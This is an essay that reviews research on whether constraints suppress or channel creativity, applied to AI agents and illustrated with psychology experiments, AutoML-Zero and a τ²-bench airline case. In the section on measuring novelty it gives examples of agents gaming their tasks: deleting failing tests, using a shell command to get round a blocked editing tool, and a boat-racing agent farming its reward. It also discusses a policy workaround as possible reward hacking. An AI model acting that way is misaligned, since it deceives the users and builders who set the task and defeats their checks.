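# Do tight constraints suppress useful novelty in AI agents or channel it?

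## Agents, constraints and useful novelty

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps, calling tools and reading what they return. Developers constrain agents by fixing the format of the answer, withholding tools, prescribing a method, or requiring the result to meet a specification. A constraint here means any external limit on what an agent or a person may use, do or produce. It is unsettled whether constraints keep agents from finding solutions that are both new and useful or help agents find them. Psychologists and management scholars have debated the same question about people for decades.

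### How an agent works

The documentation for Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, describes a coding agent repairing a program's login code. The user types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". The agent runs the project's tests, small programs that check whether the code works, and three fail. Without being told which files to open or in what order, it opens auth.ts and the file of tests. On its third turn it edits auth.ts and runs the tests again. All three pass, and the agent tells the user so.

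Underneath, the language model does one thing: given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them, about 128,000 in Meta's Llama 3. Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, write the probability of a whole text as a product,

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

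so that each token depends on all those before it. To produce text, the software draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats.

The draw has a dial, the temperature τ. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, give the formula. If the model gives token v the raw score z(v), the chance of drawing v is

exp(z(v)/τ) / Σ exp(z(u)/τ)

where the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary. Suppose only three tokens were in play, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1 their chances are about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. At 0.5 the favourite climbs to 87 per cent; at 2 it drops to 51, and the outsider rises to 19.

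Over a whole answer, these draws can add up to a tendency to answer in the same way. A model's usual answer is the one it gives most often when nothing steers it elsewhere. A higher temperature weakens this tendency, but it adds randomness to required brackets as readily as to the choice of a method. Yang and colleagues note that raising the temperature does not systematically produce deep exploration.

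A loop turns this into an agent. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The model outputs either a closing message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command to run. A program around the model, the harness, runs the command, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. Each new prompt starts with an exact copy of the old one. The model can therefore learn about the bug during the run only through text in this growing prompt. Many of the constraints also reach it this way, including the list of tools, the rules on network access and the folders it may write to. The harness can also enforce its own limits, regardless of how the model interprets the text.

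### Where builders can constrain it

One way to constrain an agent is to fix the form of its answer. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* gives the example of a sales email from which Claude must extract the key facts. The developer supplies a schema, a formal description of the fields and data types that an output must contain. This schema requires a name, an address, the plan that interests the sender, and a true-or-false entry for whether the sender wants a demonstration, and it permits no other fields. If the sender wants a demonstration only on condition that it is short, the schema has no separate field for that condition.

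The guarantee comes from constrained decoding, in which the software blocks every token that would break the schema at each step. A format request is weaker because it only instructs the model in the prompt to answer in a format such as JSON, a common notation for data, without blocking any tokens. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* describes the same blocking for the inputs of tool calls, so it can also apply partway through an agent's run.

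Anthropic's kit also lets builders block specific tools and cap the number of turns or the money spent. A cap of two turns on the login repair would have stopped the agent after it read the files but before it changed anything. When the harness refuses a tool call, the agent receives a rejection message instead of a result. Anthropic writes that the agent then typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. The dispute over constraints is largely about how useful that different approach is.

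Constraints can also apply to the method. In the strictest case, a developer codes the whole sequence of steps and the model only carries them out. Franceschelli and Musolesi call such a system a workflow, and reserve "agent" for systems in which the model directs its own steps. Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, *How Claude Code works*, describes milder constraints. In plan mode, the agent explores and proposes but does not edit the source files, and a file gives it standing instructions for the project. The same guide advises users to "delegate, don't dictate".

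A specification of the result defines what the finished work must be but leaves the method open, as the tests do in the login repair. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a far stricter case, an OpenAI product of about a million lines of code, all written by Codex. Within each part of the product, code has to sit in a fixed series of layers and may depend on other layers in one direction only. Automatic checks reject anything else. Within those limits, the team let the agent decide how to write the code. For instance, it required the code to check the shape of incoming data without specifying how, and the agent came to favor a particular library on its own. The team also tried a single large instruction file, which failed partly because it crowded out the task, and replaced it with a map of roughly 100 lines. This is one team's account with no comparison group, so it is better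 evidence of how practitioners reason than of what works.

*Creativity and Innovation under Constraints* (Acar, Tarakci and van Knippenberg, 2019) reviews 145 studies of individuals, teams and firms and sorts constraints into three classes. Input constraints are shortages of resources such as time, money, staff or equipment. Process constraints fix the steps that people must follow. Output constraints specify what the end result must contain, must not contain, or must achieve. These classes also apply to AI agents with little adjustment.

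| Class | In human work | In the login repair |
|---|---|---|
| Input | deadlines, budgets, missing equipment | blocked tools, caps on turns and spending |
| Process | formal procedures, little say over methods | a fixed workflow, plan mode |
| Output | design specifications, standards, regulations | a schema for the reply, tests that must pass, rules of architecture |

Some constraints are hard to classify. A ban forbids a named method or element and leaves the rest open. It is an output constraint if it keeps a certain library out of the finished code, and a process constraint if it rules out a way of debugging. Constrained decoding restricts every step of the writing, but when it is applied to the final reply, it fixes the form of the product, so it belongs with the output constraints. In their review, Acar and colleagues define a constraint as an external factor that limits creativity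 or innovation, which assumes the effect they go on to question. Defining it by what someone may use, do or produce leaves the effect open.

### What counts as useful novelty

Most scholars define a creative idea as one that is both new and useful. The philosopher Margaret Boden, in *Creativity in a Nutshell*, adds that it must be surprising, and she distinguishes two kinds of creativity according to whom the idea is new to. Psychological creativity, or P-creativity, requires only that the idea be new to the person who has it. Historical creativity, or H-creativity, requires that nobody, so far as we know, had the idea before. If a twelve-year-old who has never read *Macbeth* compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve, she is P-creative but not H-creative, because Shakespeare made the comparison first.

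*Creative Priming* (Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) studies psychological novelty in language models because testing it requires only a record of a model's earlier answers, whereas historical novelty is nearly impossible to establish outside a narrow set of problems such as open conjectures in mathematics. The paper also argues that the distinction is disappearing as models absorb more of what humanity knows. That is plausible if "new to the model" means absent from its training data, but less so if it means different from the answers the model tends to give, which is what the paper measures. A model may have seen a rare repair technique many times in training without ever proposing it, and the technique would still be useful to someone with a broken login page. Useful novelty, for an agent, is therefore a solution that differs from the known or usual ones, works, and is acceptable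 to the person who set the task.

Boden also distinguishes three ways of reaching new ideas. One is to combine familiar things, as cartoonists did when they drew Ken Livingstone, a mayor of London known for his love of newts, as a newt. Another is to explore a conceptual space, her term for a structured style of thinking such as the sonnet or a branch of chemistry. This is like leaving the motorway for a small road that was already on the map. The deepest is to transform the space so that people can have ideas the old style ruled out.

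A constraint on an agent shrinks its solution space, the set of all results that the task and its constraints allow. The room left for novelty depends largely on whether the remaining space is more like noughts and crosses, where players have long since made every possible move, or chess, where the number of possible moves is astronomical. Transformation means breaking the rules of a field, which an agent could do without breaking its user's rules. For example, it could overturn a habit shared by programmers everywhere while following every instruction it has.

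Franceschelli and Musolesi argued in April 2026 that agents combine and explore but cannot transform, because each action is still sampled from a model of human language. The claim is difficult to check because, as they concede, testing for transformation is an open and perhaps unsolvable problem. It may also soon be outdated, since by November Albalak and colleagues were describing models' capabilities in mathematics as seemingly superhuman.

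### Why novelty and usefulness need separate measurements

Novelty by itself is easy to produce. A computer could produce new combinations forever, as Boden points out, but most would be of little interest.

*Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examined expressions in fiction from the *New Yorker* and from language models, and measured how rare their word sequences were in the models' training data. Twenty-six professional writers then judged whether the expressions were original, made sense and fitted their context. They found only about 7 per cent of expressions original. Rarer expressions had better odds, but about 91 per cent of the judgements on the rarest quarter were still "not creative". More telling, rarer wording fitted its context less well in the prose of two open models, OLMo and OLMo-2, but not in human prose. The decline was steeper in the larger and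 newer model. A writer also marked a phrase from GPT-5, "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs", as out of place.

One remedy is to require a minimum level of appropriateness before scoring novelty. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) scores the novelty of a model's words only if they are related closely enough to a cue. Every model tested met this requirement, so plotting novelty against appropriateness was more informative. Basic models clustered at high novelty and low appropriateness, and would have looked like the creative ones if judged on novelty alone.

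Albalak and colleagues multiply a response's average distance from a set of reference answers by a quality score between 0 and 1. A response with distance 0.9 and quality 0.1 scores 0.09, and one with distance 0.4 and quality 0.5 scores 0.20. Adding the two numbers would have ranked the first response higher, even though it is close to gibberish. But the product is still too coarse for judging constraints, because a schema might make answers both better and more alike, and the score could stay the same.

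A researcher comparing free agents with constrained ones can also mistake disobedience for originality. *GENIE* (2026), which proposes a measure of novelty apart from quality, points to models that follow instructions poorly and show greater diversity despite their lower quality. The agent in the login repair could delete the three failing tests so that none fail. If the builder has blocked the editing tool, the agent could rewrite the file through a shell command. Both tricks might be new and might work in a narrow sense, but the first would not give the user the working login they asked for, and the second would break the builder's ban on editing. Neither is useful, because usefulness includes being acceptable to whoever set the task. If such tricks counted, every escape from a constraint would be recorded as a creative success.

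The same problem appears in how people score results. An evaluator is a program or person that scores a finished solution without prescribing how to reach it. Yang and colleagues recall a boat-racing game in which the designers rewarded an agent for collecting items as well as for winning. The agent circled a small area, collecting the same items, and never finished the race. They also recall Move 37, a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo, which they credit to a reward that did not prescribe how to play. Both agents were free to choose how to play, but only AlphaGo's reward matched what its designers wanted.

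### Three views

One view is that tight constraints suppress useful novelty because they remove options that may include the best new solution. Another is that they channel it, because people and models fall back on the usual answer when unconstrained. A third is that the effect depends on the amount and kind of constraint, so a limit that helps at one strength or in one place can do harm in another.

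These views lead to different testable predictions. A constraint should mostly remove good unusual answers if the suppression view is right, but mostly remove the usual answer that was crowding them out if the channelling view is right. On the suppression view, a required output format should reduce accuracy and variety, while on the third view the size of the reduction should depend on the format and the task. When a ban removes the usual method, the agent may find a different one that works, as the channelling view predicts, or only a worse version of the old one. A larger set of tools may widen the agent's search or clutter it. If constraints suppress novelty, agents with more freedom over their method should find better solutions, provided the evaluator counts only solutions that follow the user's rules.

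## The case that tight constraints suppress useful novelty

### The argument from unforeseen solutions

The view that tight constraints suppress useful novelty rests on the fact that builders can't foresee every good solution. They can check that an agent's constraints allow the good solutions people already know, but not the ones no one has thought of. A programmer will notice if a new rule excludes a familiar repair to the login page, and will loosen the rule. But if the rule excludes a better, unfamiliar repair, the agent never proposes it and the builder never learns of the loss. Over time, as builders correct the mistakes they notice, the ones that remain are those that exclude unknown solutions.

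Tighter constraints make this worse. A loose rule allows some solutions beyond the known ones, including a few new ones by chance. A tight rule allows little beyond current practice, so any good solution it excludes is probably unfamiliar.

Part of the argument is plain logic. Let v(x) be the value of a solution x, S the full solution space, and S′ the part of it that a constraint leaves open. Then

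max v(x) over S′ ≤ max v(x) over S

Removing options can lower the value of the best available solution or leave it unchanged, but cannot raise it.

Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) made this case for machine learning in *AutoML-Zero*. Researchers in their field, AutoML, use programs to search for good learning systems, and they usually supply the search with parts designed by experts. Real and colleagues argued that these parts bias the results towards designs people would have produced anyway, and that a short list of parts leaves fewer options. They added that composing a good list is hard work, which defeats the purpose of automating the research. In a blog post about the project, Real and Liang (2020) compared the usual approach to building a house from prefabricated rooms instead of bricks and mortar.

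*Creativity and fixation in the real world* (Crilly, 2019) describes several cases in engineering history where experts overlooked an option that was open to them all along. The designers of the gas turbine took almost a decade to reach one solution because, by one account, the example of the steam turbine hid a choice they were free to make. In another case, the industrial designer Kenneth Grange was working on a new train and found that its locomotive had buffers, which are used to shunt separate carriages, even though the train would stay permanently coupled. The engineers had only ever made locomotives and carriages separately, and their chief acknowledged that they had overlooked the point. Grange removed the buffers and improved the aerodynamics. A specification written by those engineers would probably have required buffers.

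These stories have two weaknesses as evidence for the suppression view. Crilly warns that the turbine story is an anecdote and that nobody knows what data support it. More importantly, no rule stopped the engineers in either case, yet they did not use their freedom. Someone who believes constraints are valuable would expect this.

The logical part of the argument also has a gap, because the inequality concerns the best solution that exists, not the best one a searcher will find. Suppose a space holds a million designs, ten of them excellent, and an agent can test 100 at random. Its chance of finding an excellent one is about 0.1 per cent. If a constraint cuts the space to 1,000 designs and only two of the excellent ones survive, the chance rises to roughly 19 per cent. A defender of the suppression view can answer that the two survivors are probably the most conventional of the ten. Whether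 that answer succeeds depends on how builders choose their boundaries and how well agents search, both empirical questions.

### Pressure and examples in experiments with people

The psychologist Teresa Amabile and her colleagues found that three kinds of outside control reduced creativity: expecting the work to be judged (1979), agreeing in advance to do the task for a reward (1986), and being under surveillance (1990). *The Green Eggs and Ham Hypothesis* (Haught-Tromp, 2016) cites all three papers.

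None of the three removes any options. Someone working under observation can still make anything an unobserved person can. The harm must therefore come from the pressure and not from a smaller solution space, so these experiments do not test the argument from unforeseen solutions. They support a separate claim, that control can reduce creativity even when it forbids nothing. In organisations, pressure and restrictions often occur together, since a manager who prescribes a method will usually also check that people follow it.

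Haught-Tromp replies that the harm is specific to social control, and that constraints on the task itself tend to help. A schema or a short list of tools constrains an agent's task. If people lose creativity because they feel controlled, it is unclear what the equivalent would be in a language model, and the experiments give no reason to expect an agent to do worse because a harness records its steps. Amabile's work is therefore weak evidence about how to constrain agents, though it is strong evidence about how to manage people.

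Research on design fixation, the tendency to stay too close to examples or familiar solutions, is more relevant because it concerns where people search. Jansson and Smith reported the first laboratory experiments on it in 1991. The participants were senior engineering students and practising mechanical engineers, according to *Design fixation a cognitive model*. One task was to design a bicycle rack for a car. According to *Car-Mounted Bicycle Rack*, an entry in a collection of design problems, the rack and the bicycle should both be easy to mount, and the rack should fit all bicycles and cars without damaging either. Half the participants received only the problem. The others also received a drawing of a possible solution, on the pretext that it showed the format for their answers.

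The drawings had deliberate flaws, some of which contradicted the brief, yet participants who had seen them repeated the drawings' features more often than the control group did. According to Crilly, this happened even when the experimenters told participants to avoid particular features. Perttula and Liikkanen (2006) note in *Exposure Effects in Design Idea Generation* that the effect appeared in all four design problems and among experienced designers as well as students.

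Later work found design fixation even among people who teach design. In *A Study of Design Fixation, Its Mitigation and Perception*, Linsey, Tseng and colleagues gave 31 workshop participants, most of them engineering academics, 45 minutes to devise ways of shelling peanuts without electricity in places such as Haiti and West Africa. One group saw a poor example, a petrol-powered press that crushed the shells but did not separate out the nuts. That group produced fewer ideas than the control group, reused more of the example's features, and proposed petrol engines more often. A third group saw the same example with analogies and a list of other energy sources. It reused fewer of the example's features than the group that saw the example alone, although some of the differences between these two groups were too small to be conclusive with so few participants.

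Smith, who co-wrote the 1991 study, later explained the effect through memory in *The Constraining Effects of Initial Ideas*. He argues that retrieving an idea makes it easier to retrieve again, which makes competing ideas harder to retrieve. He illustrates this with the psychologist Abraham Luchins's water-jar puzzles, in which people must measure out a volume using three jars, A, B and C. After several puzzles that can all be solved with the formula B − A − 2C, people apply it automatically. They can then get stuck on a puzzle such as one with jars of 28, 76 and 3 units and a target of 25, where the formula gives 42 but the simpler A − C gives the answer.

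On the suppression view, even a mild hint can narrow a search. If a drawing, which forbids nothing, can keep trained engineers away from better designs, a rule that fixes the method should do so more reliably. Builders who give an agent one worked example alongside its instructions may run a similar risk.

However, the finding is less secure than its fame suggests. Purcell, Williams and colleagues (1993) reported in *Fixation Effects* that attempts to replicate it had largely failed. In their own experiment, the effect appeared only when they used the original drawing with designers from the original discipline. But Chrysikou and Weisberg (2003), in *The Use of Pictorial Examples in Problem Solving*, found fixation among 89 undergraduates who were not designers.

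Researchers also disagree about what the copying means. Perttula and Liikkanen point out that a designer may deliberately reuse a part that works and concentrate on the rest. They also suggest that an example can use up a common idea that people would otherwise have produced themselves, which makes them seem less inventive when they aren't. In an earlier experiment, they found that people who saw examples at the start covered fewer categories of ideas than people who saw them after twenty minutes. Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan (2015), in *Fixation or inspiration?*, pooled 43 design studies and found that examples led to fewer categories of ideas but more novel ones. This complicates the suppression view, which tends to treat a narrower search as less original. Agogué, Kazakçi and colleagues (2011), in *The Impact of Examples on Creative Design*, proposed that some examples restrict people while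 others stimulate them.

The strongest objection to this argument comes from Chrysikou and Weisberg's experiment, in which fixation disappeared among participants who saw the flawed example but were told not to reproduce its problematic elements. Their later paper, *Following the wrong footsteps*, reports more cautiously that such instructions can diminish the effect. Jansson and Smith had found that they did not work, so the evidence conflicts. But an instruction to avoid certain elements is itself a constraint, so where it worked, adding a constraint freed people from an example that had narrowed their thinking.

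### AutoML-Zero and the price of a wide space

Real and colleagues tested the argument about prefabricated parts by replacing the expert-designed components with 65 basic operations of the sort people learn by the end of high school, such as adding numbers or multiplying a vector by a matrix. They left out derivatives and every concept specific to machine learning. Each candidate was a short program with three parts, which set up its memory, made predictions and learned from the correct answers. Their evolutionary search started from empty programs, then repeatedly copied one of the better performers with a random change and discarded the oldest program.

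In a run on small image-classification tasks, the search first produced simple linear models with fixed weights. It then found gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a model's weights to reduce its errors, although it had no operation for computing gradients. The best program also added noise to its inputs, multiplied inputs together, normalised its gradients and accumulated its weights during training. Researchers had already invented close relatives of all these techniques.

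The team then compared this program with two hand-designed systems, a logistic regression and a two-layer neural network, at telling pairs of image classes apart. They tuned the hand-designed systems with as much computing power as they had used to find and tune the evolved program.

| Images | Evolved program | Two-layer neural network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 84.06% | 82.22% | 77.65% |
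| SVHN (house numbers) | 88.12% | 85.14% | 59.58% |
| ImageNet, reduced in size | 80.78% | 78.44% | 76.44% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 98.60% | 98.21% | 97.90% |

The evolved program outperformed the baselines on every dataset, including three that the team had not used in the search. This counts against the idea that a search without expert-designed components must produce worse solutions. But the baselines were far from the best systems of 2020, and Real and Liang acknowledged in their blog post that they had "yet to evolve fundamentally new algorithms". In Boden's terms, the discoveries were new to the search but not to history. The experiment showed that a search through a wide space can rediscover good human ideas, but it did not show that such a search can go beyond them.

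It also took a lot of computation. The main experiment ran on 10,000 processor cores, and the standard run lasted five days, or about 137 years on a single core. Even for a trivial task, as few as one program in a trillion might be any good. At the highest reported speed, 10,000 programs a second, one core would need about three years to test a trillion programs. Random search succeeded only on the simplest problems.

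Designers of conventional AutoML, by contrast, pack their search spaces so densely with good solutions that sophisticated search methods often do only slightly better than random choice. Real and colleagues also report that, within two years, comparable searches for neural network designs went from needing hundreds of graphics processors to needing one, which they credit to better search spaces. This is a large benefit of well-chosen constraints, and a team with an ordinary budget would be right to take it.

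The project itself relied on constraints for its most celebrated result, the rediscovery of a complete two-layer neural network trained by backpropagation. Backpropagation works out how each weight contributed to an error. For that experiment, the team allowed only operations that such networks use and fixed the length of each part of the program to match a known solution. They also generated the data with a neural network to ensure that a good solution existed. They relaxed these restrictions for the image tasks, where the search found the other techniques. In further experiments, they saved time by starting from the network they had already evolved. With only 80 training examples, 8 of 30 runs added helpful noise to the network, and none of 30 did so with 800 examples. With a short training period, all 30 runs evolved a learning rate that shrank over time, against 3 of 30 with a longer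 one. The search still adapted to each task from a narrow starting point, though again researchers already knew these adaptations.

The gaps in Real and colleagues' search space support the argument from unforeseen solutions better than the accuracy figures do. The researchers tried hard to keep their own assumptions out of the space, but some remained. For simplicity, their programs handled one training example at a time, which ruled out batch normalisation, a technique that works on groups of examples. The space also could not represent convolution, the operation behind many successful image classifiers. The team could identify these gaps because both techniques were already well known. If the same design choices had excluded an equally good technique that nobody had invented, no one would have known.

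### An answer the test did not allow for

Another case for the suppression view involves the kind of agent people now deploy. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, which announced the model's release in November 2025, describes a scenario from τ²-bench, a test of how agents handle realistic conversations and tasks. The model acts as an airline service agent. A distressed customer with a basic economy ticket wants to move his flights by two days. The airline's policy forbids changes to basic economy flights, so the expected response is to refuse.

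The model instead searched the policy for other options and found a clause allowing any passenger, including those in basic economy, to change cabin as long as the flights stayed the same. Passengers in higher cabins could change their flights. The model therefore proposed upgrading the customer to economy or business, then changing the flights. It noted that this would cost the customer more but was "a legitimate path within the policy". The test scored the answer as a failure because its designers had not anticipated it.

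This is very nearly the situation the argument describes. The scoring accepted only the outcome chosen in advance, although a better one existed. If a developer had built the same expectation into a fixed workflow, with an automatic refusal for every basic economy ticket, the customer would never have heard of the upgrade. The case also shows how such losses stay hidden. Anyone who looked only at the score would have concluded that the model had made a mistake, and people learned otherwise because someone read the transcript.

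However, this is a single example, chosen by the company selling the model, and it fits the view that constraints channel novelty about as well. The airline's ban on flight changes did not prevent the new solution and may well have prompted it. If the rules had allowed basic economy passengers to change their flights, the model would presumably have made the change and not looked for another solution. The policy forbade one step and left others open, while the scoring accepted only one outcome and so rejected the good answer. A defender of the suppression view can accept this and still argue that the tighter of the two limits was harmful.

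It is also unclear whether the solution was acceptable to whoever set the task. Anthropic calls it insightful and legitimate, but adds that in other contexts, finding clever paths around intended constraints could count as reward hacking, which means gaming rules or objectives in unintended ways. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 arrives with Anthropic cutting prices by two thirds* describes it as a "two-step workaround". Each step was within the written policy, and the customer would have paid for the upgrade. An airline that wanted the extra revenue might teach the idea to its staff, but one that sold basic economy cheaply because those passengers could not change their plans might quickly close the loophole.

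## The case that tight constraints channel useful novelty

The airline agent looked for the upgrade because the policy ruled out the obvious step. People who think constraints channel novelty believe this is typical. Without constraints, a person searches the easy places, finds a familiar answer and stops. A constraint that excludes this answer keeps the person searching. It also excludes many other options, so the person can explore the rest in more depth. On this view, the locomotive engineers would have searched further if someone had forbidden buffers.

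Since people rarely get near the best solution available, what matters more is where they begin to look.

### The path of least resistance

The psychologist Thomas Ward uses the term structured imagination for people's tendency to model new ideas on old ones. In one experiment, he and his colleagues asked 71 students to imagine a planet very different from Earth and draw an animal that lived there. Of the creatures they drew, 99 per cent had a familiar sense organ, such as eyes or ears, 97 per cent had familiar limbs, wings or fins, and 91 per cent were symmetrical. Creatures by the 45 students who said they had worked from particular Earth animals scored lower for originality than the others, at 3.18 against 4.34 on a seven-point scale.

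Ward's explanation is that people asked for something new follow a path of least resistance. They tend to recall a specific example of the kind of thing required and carry its features over. To find out which examples people recall, the researchers had 30 other students list the first 20 animals that came to mind. The animals that appeared most often and earliest on these lists were generally the ones the first group had used as models. Once the researchers allowed for how readily an animal came to mind, its familiarity and likeability made no difference.

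Asking for creativity only partly broke the habit of starting from real examples. When students had to invent a fruit, 66 per cent of those without special instructions said they had started from real fruit or similar plants. The figure was 62 per cent among those told to be as creative as they could, and 48 per cent among those told to use their wildest imagination and not feel bound by fruit on Earth. Both instructions raised originality scores, from about 2.6 to just over 3.1.

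Ward and his colleagues also tested a restriction instead of encouragement, and it did not stop people from starting from familiar tools. They asked 135 students to invent a tool for intelligent aliens, and told about half of them that the aliens had no arms, legs or other appendages. Of the students given this restriction, 72 per cent worked from real tools, compared with 64 per cent of the rest. They kept the hammer but changed how the aliens would hold it. Only 23 per cent of them drew a handle, compared with 73 per cent of the unrestricted students, and 39 per cent added a mouthpiece, compared with 1 per cent. The researchers suggest that adapting the tool took up effort that students might have spent moving away from familiar tools.

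This result considerably narrows the claim that constraints channel novelty, because the constraint produced novelty only in the part of the design it affected. To move people off the usual answer, a constraint probably has to exclude their starting point, so banning hammers might have worked better than specifying that the aliens had no hands.

*The Role of Imagination in Exemplar Generation* raises a different objection, that the materials in such experiments cue familiar examples. A student asked for an "animal" will naturally think of animals they know. Some of the conformity may therefore come from the task's wording rather than from a general tendency in unconstrained thinking. The objection is fair, though most briefs outside the laboratory also use familiar words. Asking an agent to fix a login page, for example, cues the login pages in its model's training data.

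### Excluding the familiar and naming a replacement

In *Thinking Inside the Tool Box*, the psychologist Patricia Stokes (2014) argues that experts who are free to do anything repeat what has worked best for them before. To break this habit, in her view, they need a pair of constraints, one that rules out a specific element of the existing solution and another that promotes the search for a substitute.

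Her example is the American painter Chuck Close, who trained as an Abstract Expressionist and then changed his style three times. She describes each change by what he excluded and what he replaced it with.

| New style | What Close excluded | What he put in its place |
|---|---|---|
| Black-and-white enlargements | abstraction, colour, the paintbrush | portraits, black and white, the airbrush |
| Three-colour separations | black and white, the airbrush, mixed colours | full colour, the paintbrush, colours laid over one another |
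| Prismatic grids | a hidden grid, a continuous surface, complete planning | a visible grid, a fragmented surface, improvisation |

Close said that "every change begins with a new rule", and the second change shows how specific these rules were. He had made his name with huge, sharply detailed faces in black and white. When he brought back colour, he would not mix it. He painted the whole face in magenta, then over it in cyan, then in yellow, as a commercial printer builds up a colour photograph.

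Constraints can also come from outside. In *Crossing Disciplines*, Stokes describes how Henri Matisse, confined to bed and unable to paint at an easel, cut shapes out of coloured paper and had assistants paste them up. Cutting produced line and shape at once, which brought him closer to the art of pure line and pure colour he had pursued for decades. But Stokes also thinks the cut-outs may have been the inevitable product of Matisse's earlier work, in which case his illness mattered less than it first appears.

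The same paper argues that a constraint can be too tight to be useful. Painting by numbers specifies every step and has one correct result, so it leaves no room for innovation. A fixed workflow is the equivalent for an agent. Stokes's theory supports rules that strictly exclude one element but leave open what replaces it, not tight control in general.

The case studies are weak evidence, however. Almost any change of style can be described afterwards as a list of exclusions and replacements, so the lists do not show that the rules caused the change. The studies also leave out painters who set themselves equally strict rules and produced nothing of interest. Close chose his own rules after years of training, knew exactly which habit he wanted to break, and could drop a rule that didn't work, whereas someone building an agent often has to settle on its constraints before seeing its usual answer.

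Tromp (2023), in *Integrated Constraints in Creativity*, develops a similar distinction between exclusionary and focusing constraints, and also sorts constraints by flexibility into fixed, flexible and "faux-fixed". The locomotive buffers, which only seemed compulsory, would presumably be faux-fixed. Her earlier experiments, published under the name Haught-Tromp, are the most direct test of the channelling view in this line of research, but they are hard to interpret because they used a constraint that both excluded and focused.

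### Greeting cards with a frog in them

Haught-Tromp recruited 64 students at Rider University to write two-line rhymes for greeting cards, with messages such as "Happy birthday", "I am sorry" and "Feel better". In one block of the experiment, each rhyme had to include a given noun: shirt, vest, dog, frog, doll, kite, drum or harp. The other block had no required nouns. Half the students did the block with required nouns first. Haught-Tromp asked for rhymes that were unusual and striking but still suited the occasion, and set no time limit.

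She excluded five students who had not followed the instructions or had finished fewer than half the rhymes. Three psychology students then rated the rhymes from 1 to 10 for creativity, without knowing the hypothesis or which condition each rhyme came from. The rhymes with a required noun averaged 5.18, against 4.29 for the others. One student who had to use "dog" compared their love to a dog's love of its bone and a teenager's love of a phone. A student with no required noun wrote, "I will write you a letter / To help you feel better."

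The order of the two blocks also mattered.

| Average rating | Students who began with required nouns | Students who began without them |
|---|---|---|
| Rhymes with a required noun | 5.23 | 5.14 |
| Rhymes without one | 4.80 | 3.83 |

The cleanest comparison is between the rhymes that each group wrote first, before the other condition could influence them. Their scores differ by 1.4 points (5.23 against 3.83), compared with 0.9 overall. The bottom row shows that students wrote better unconstrained rhymes if they had already worked with required nouns. Ordinary practice is an unlikely explanation, because the rhymes with required nouns were no better when they came second.

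In a second experiment, 48 other students, two of whom she excluded, supplied the nouns themselves by writing down the first four concrete ones that came to mind. They then had to build a rhyme around each. These rhymes averaged 5.13, compared with 4.36 for rhymes without a required noun. The carry-over appeared again but was smaller, with unconstrained rhymes averaging 4.60 when written after the constrained block and 4.14 when written before it.

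Haught-Tromp explains the results through associations in memory. The word "birthday" brings to mind cake, candles and gifts, which lead to the usual verses. A required word such as "frog" brings its own associations, and the writer has to connect them to the birthday. Far fewer birthday rhymes include a frog, so the writer can explore them more deeply.

The evidence is narrow. All the writers attended one university, took part for course credit, and wrote only short rhymes. The judges were students too, and their agreement was moderate, at 0.62 in the first experiment and 0.52 in the second, where 1 would be perfect. They gave each rhyme a single score for creativity, so we can't tell whether the nouns made the rhymes more novel, better suited to the occasion, or both. Haught-Tromp says it remains to be seen whether the carry-over extends to a different task, and whether this kind of constraint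 works in other fields.

A more serious difficulty is that the noun also gives the writer an idea. Requiring a frog rules out most birthday rhymes, but it also puts something surprising on the card. A judge who enjoys the surprise will credit the student, although the experimenter chose the frog, so part of the higher rating may be due to the experimenter. The second experiment only partly meets this objection, because the nouns came from the students but the procedure still paired them with messages that had not suggested them.

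The students still wrote better rhymes in the later block, when they had no nouns to prompt them, so the cue cannot be the whole explanation. They may have learned a technique, such as choosing a concrete object and building the rhyme around it. Without the restriction, one student wrote an apology involving a thin hippo, and another wished a friend a recovery happier than a mouse with half a ton of cheese. But if the technique works without the restriction, then the restriction was a way of teaching it, and a sentence of advice might have taught it just as well.

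Haught-Tromp did not test two conditions that would help separate the explanations. In one, participants would see a noun without having to use it. In the other, they would be forbidden to use the usual birthday words but would not receive a noun. The difference matters for building agents. If the benefit comes from the cue, a builder could add an unexpected suggestion to the prompt without forbidding anything. If it comes from the restriction, the builder would have to forbid something, as some researchers have done by banning common programming techniques.

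### Inventing from given parts

Experiments on invention rely less on language. In a method devised by the psychologist Ronald Finke, people mentally combine three simple parts and then find a use for the result. *Domain-Specificity of Creativity* reuses this method. In one task, participants had two minutes to make something in the category of transport from a pot, a cross and a sphere. They could move, rotate and resize the parts but not change their basic structure.

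Finke's original version had 15 parts and eight categories, according to *Does Labelling Preinventive Forms Cause Functional Fixedness?* (Preis, 2020), a student thesis based on the same method. Preis reports that highly creative inventions were most common when the experimenter, not the participant, set the category. Haught-Tromp cites Finke's research, which he continued with Ward and Smith, as showing that people produced better and more original objects when they had to make a useful tool.

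However, the timing of the constraint seems to matter. Smith, Ward and Finke, in *Paradoxes, Principles, and Prospects for the Future of Creative Cognition*, report that people invented more creative things if they had no specific purpose in mind while first combining the parts. This is likely because someone who knows they must make a chair will start arranging the parts into one, while someone who makes an odd shape first and then learns that it must be furniture has to interpret it in a way they would not have planned.

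Finke's work partly supports the channelling view but also complicates it. Restricting the parts and imposing a category can push people away from familiar objects, but stating the goal too early may lead them back to those objects. Agents normally receive their goal in the first prompt, so a builder who wanted to copy Finke's procedure would have to let the agent generate material before telling it what the material was for. That makes more sense for designing a toy than for repairing a login page, where it makes little sense.

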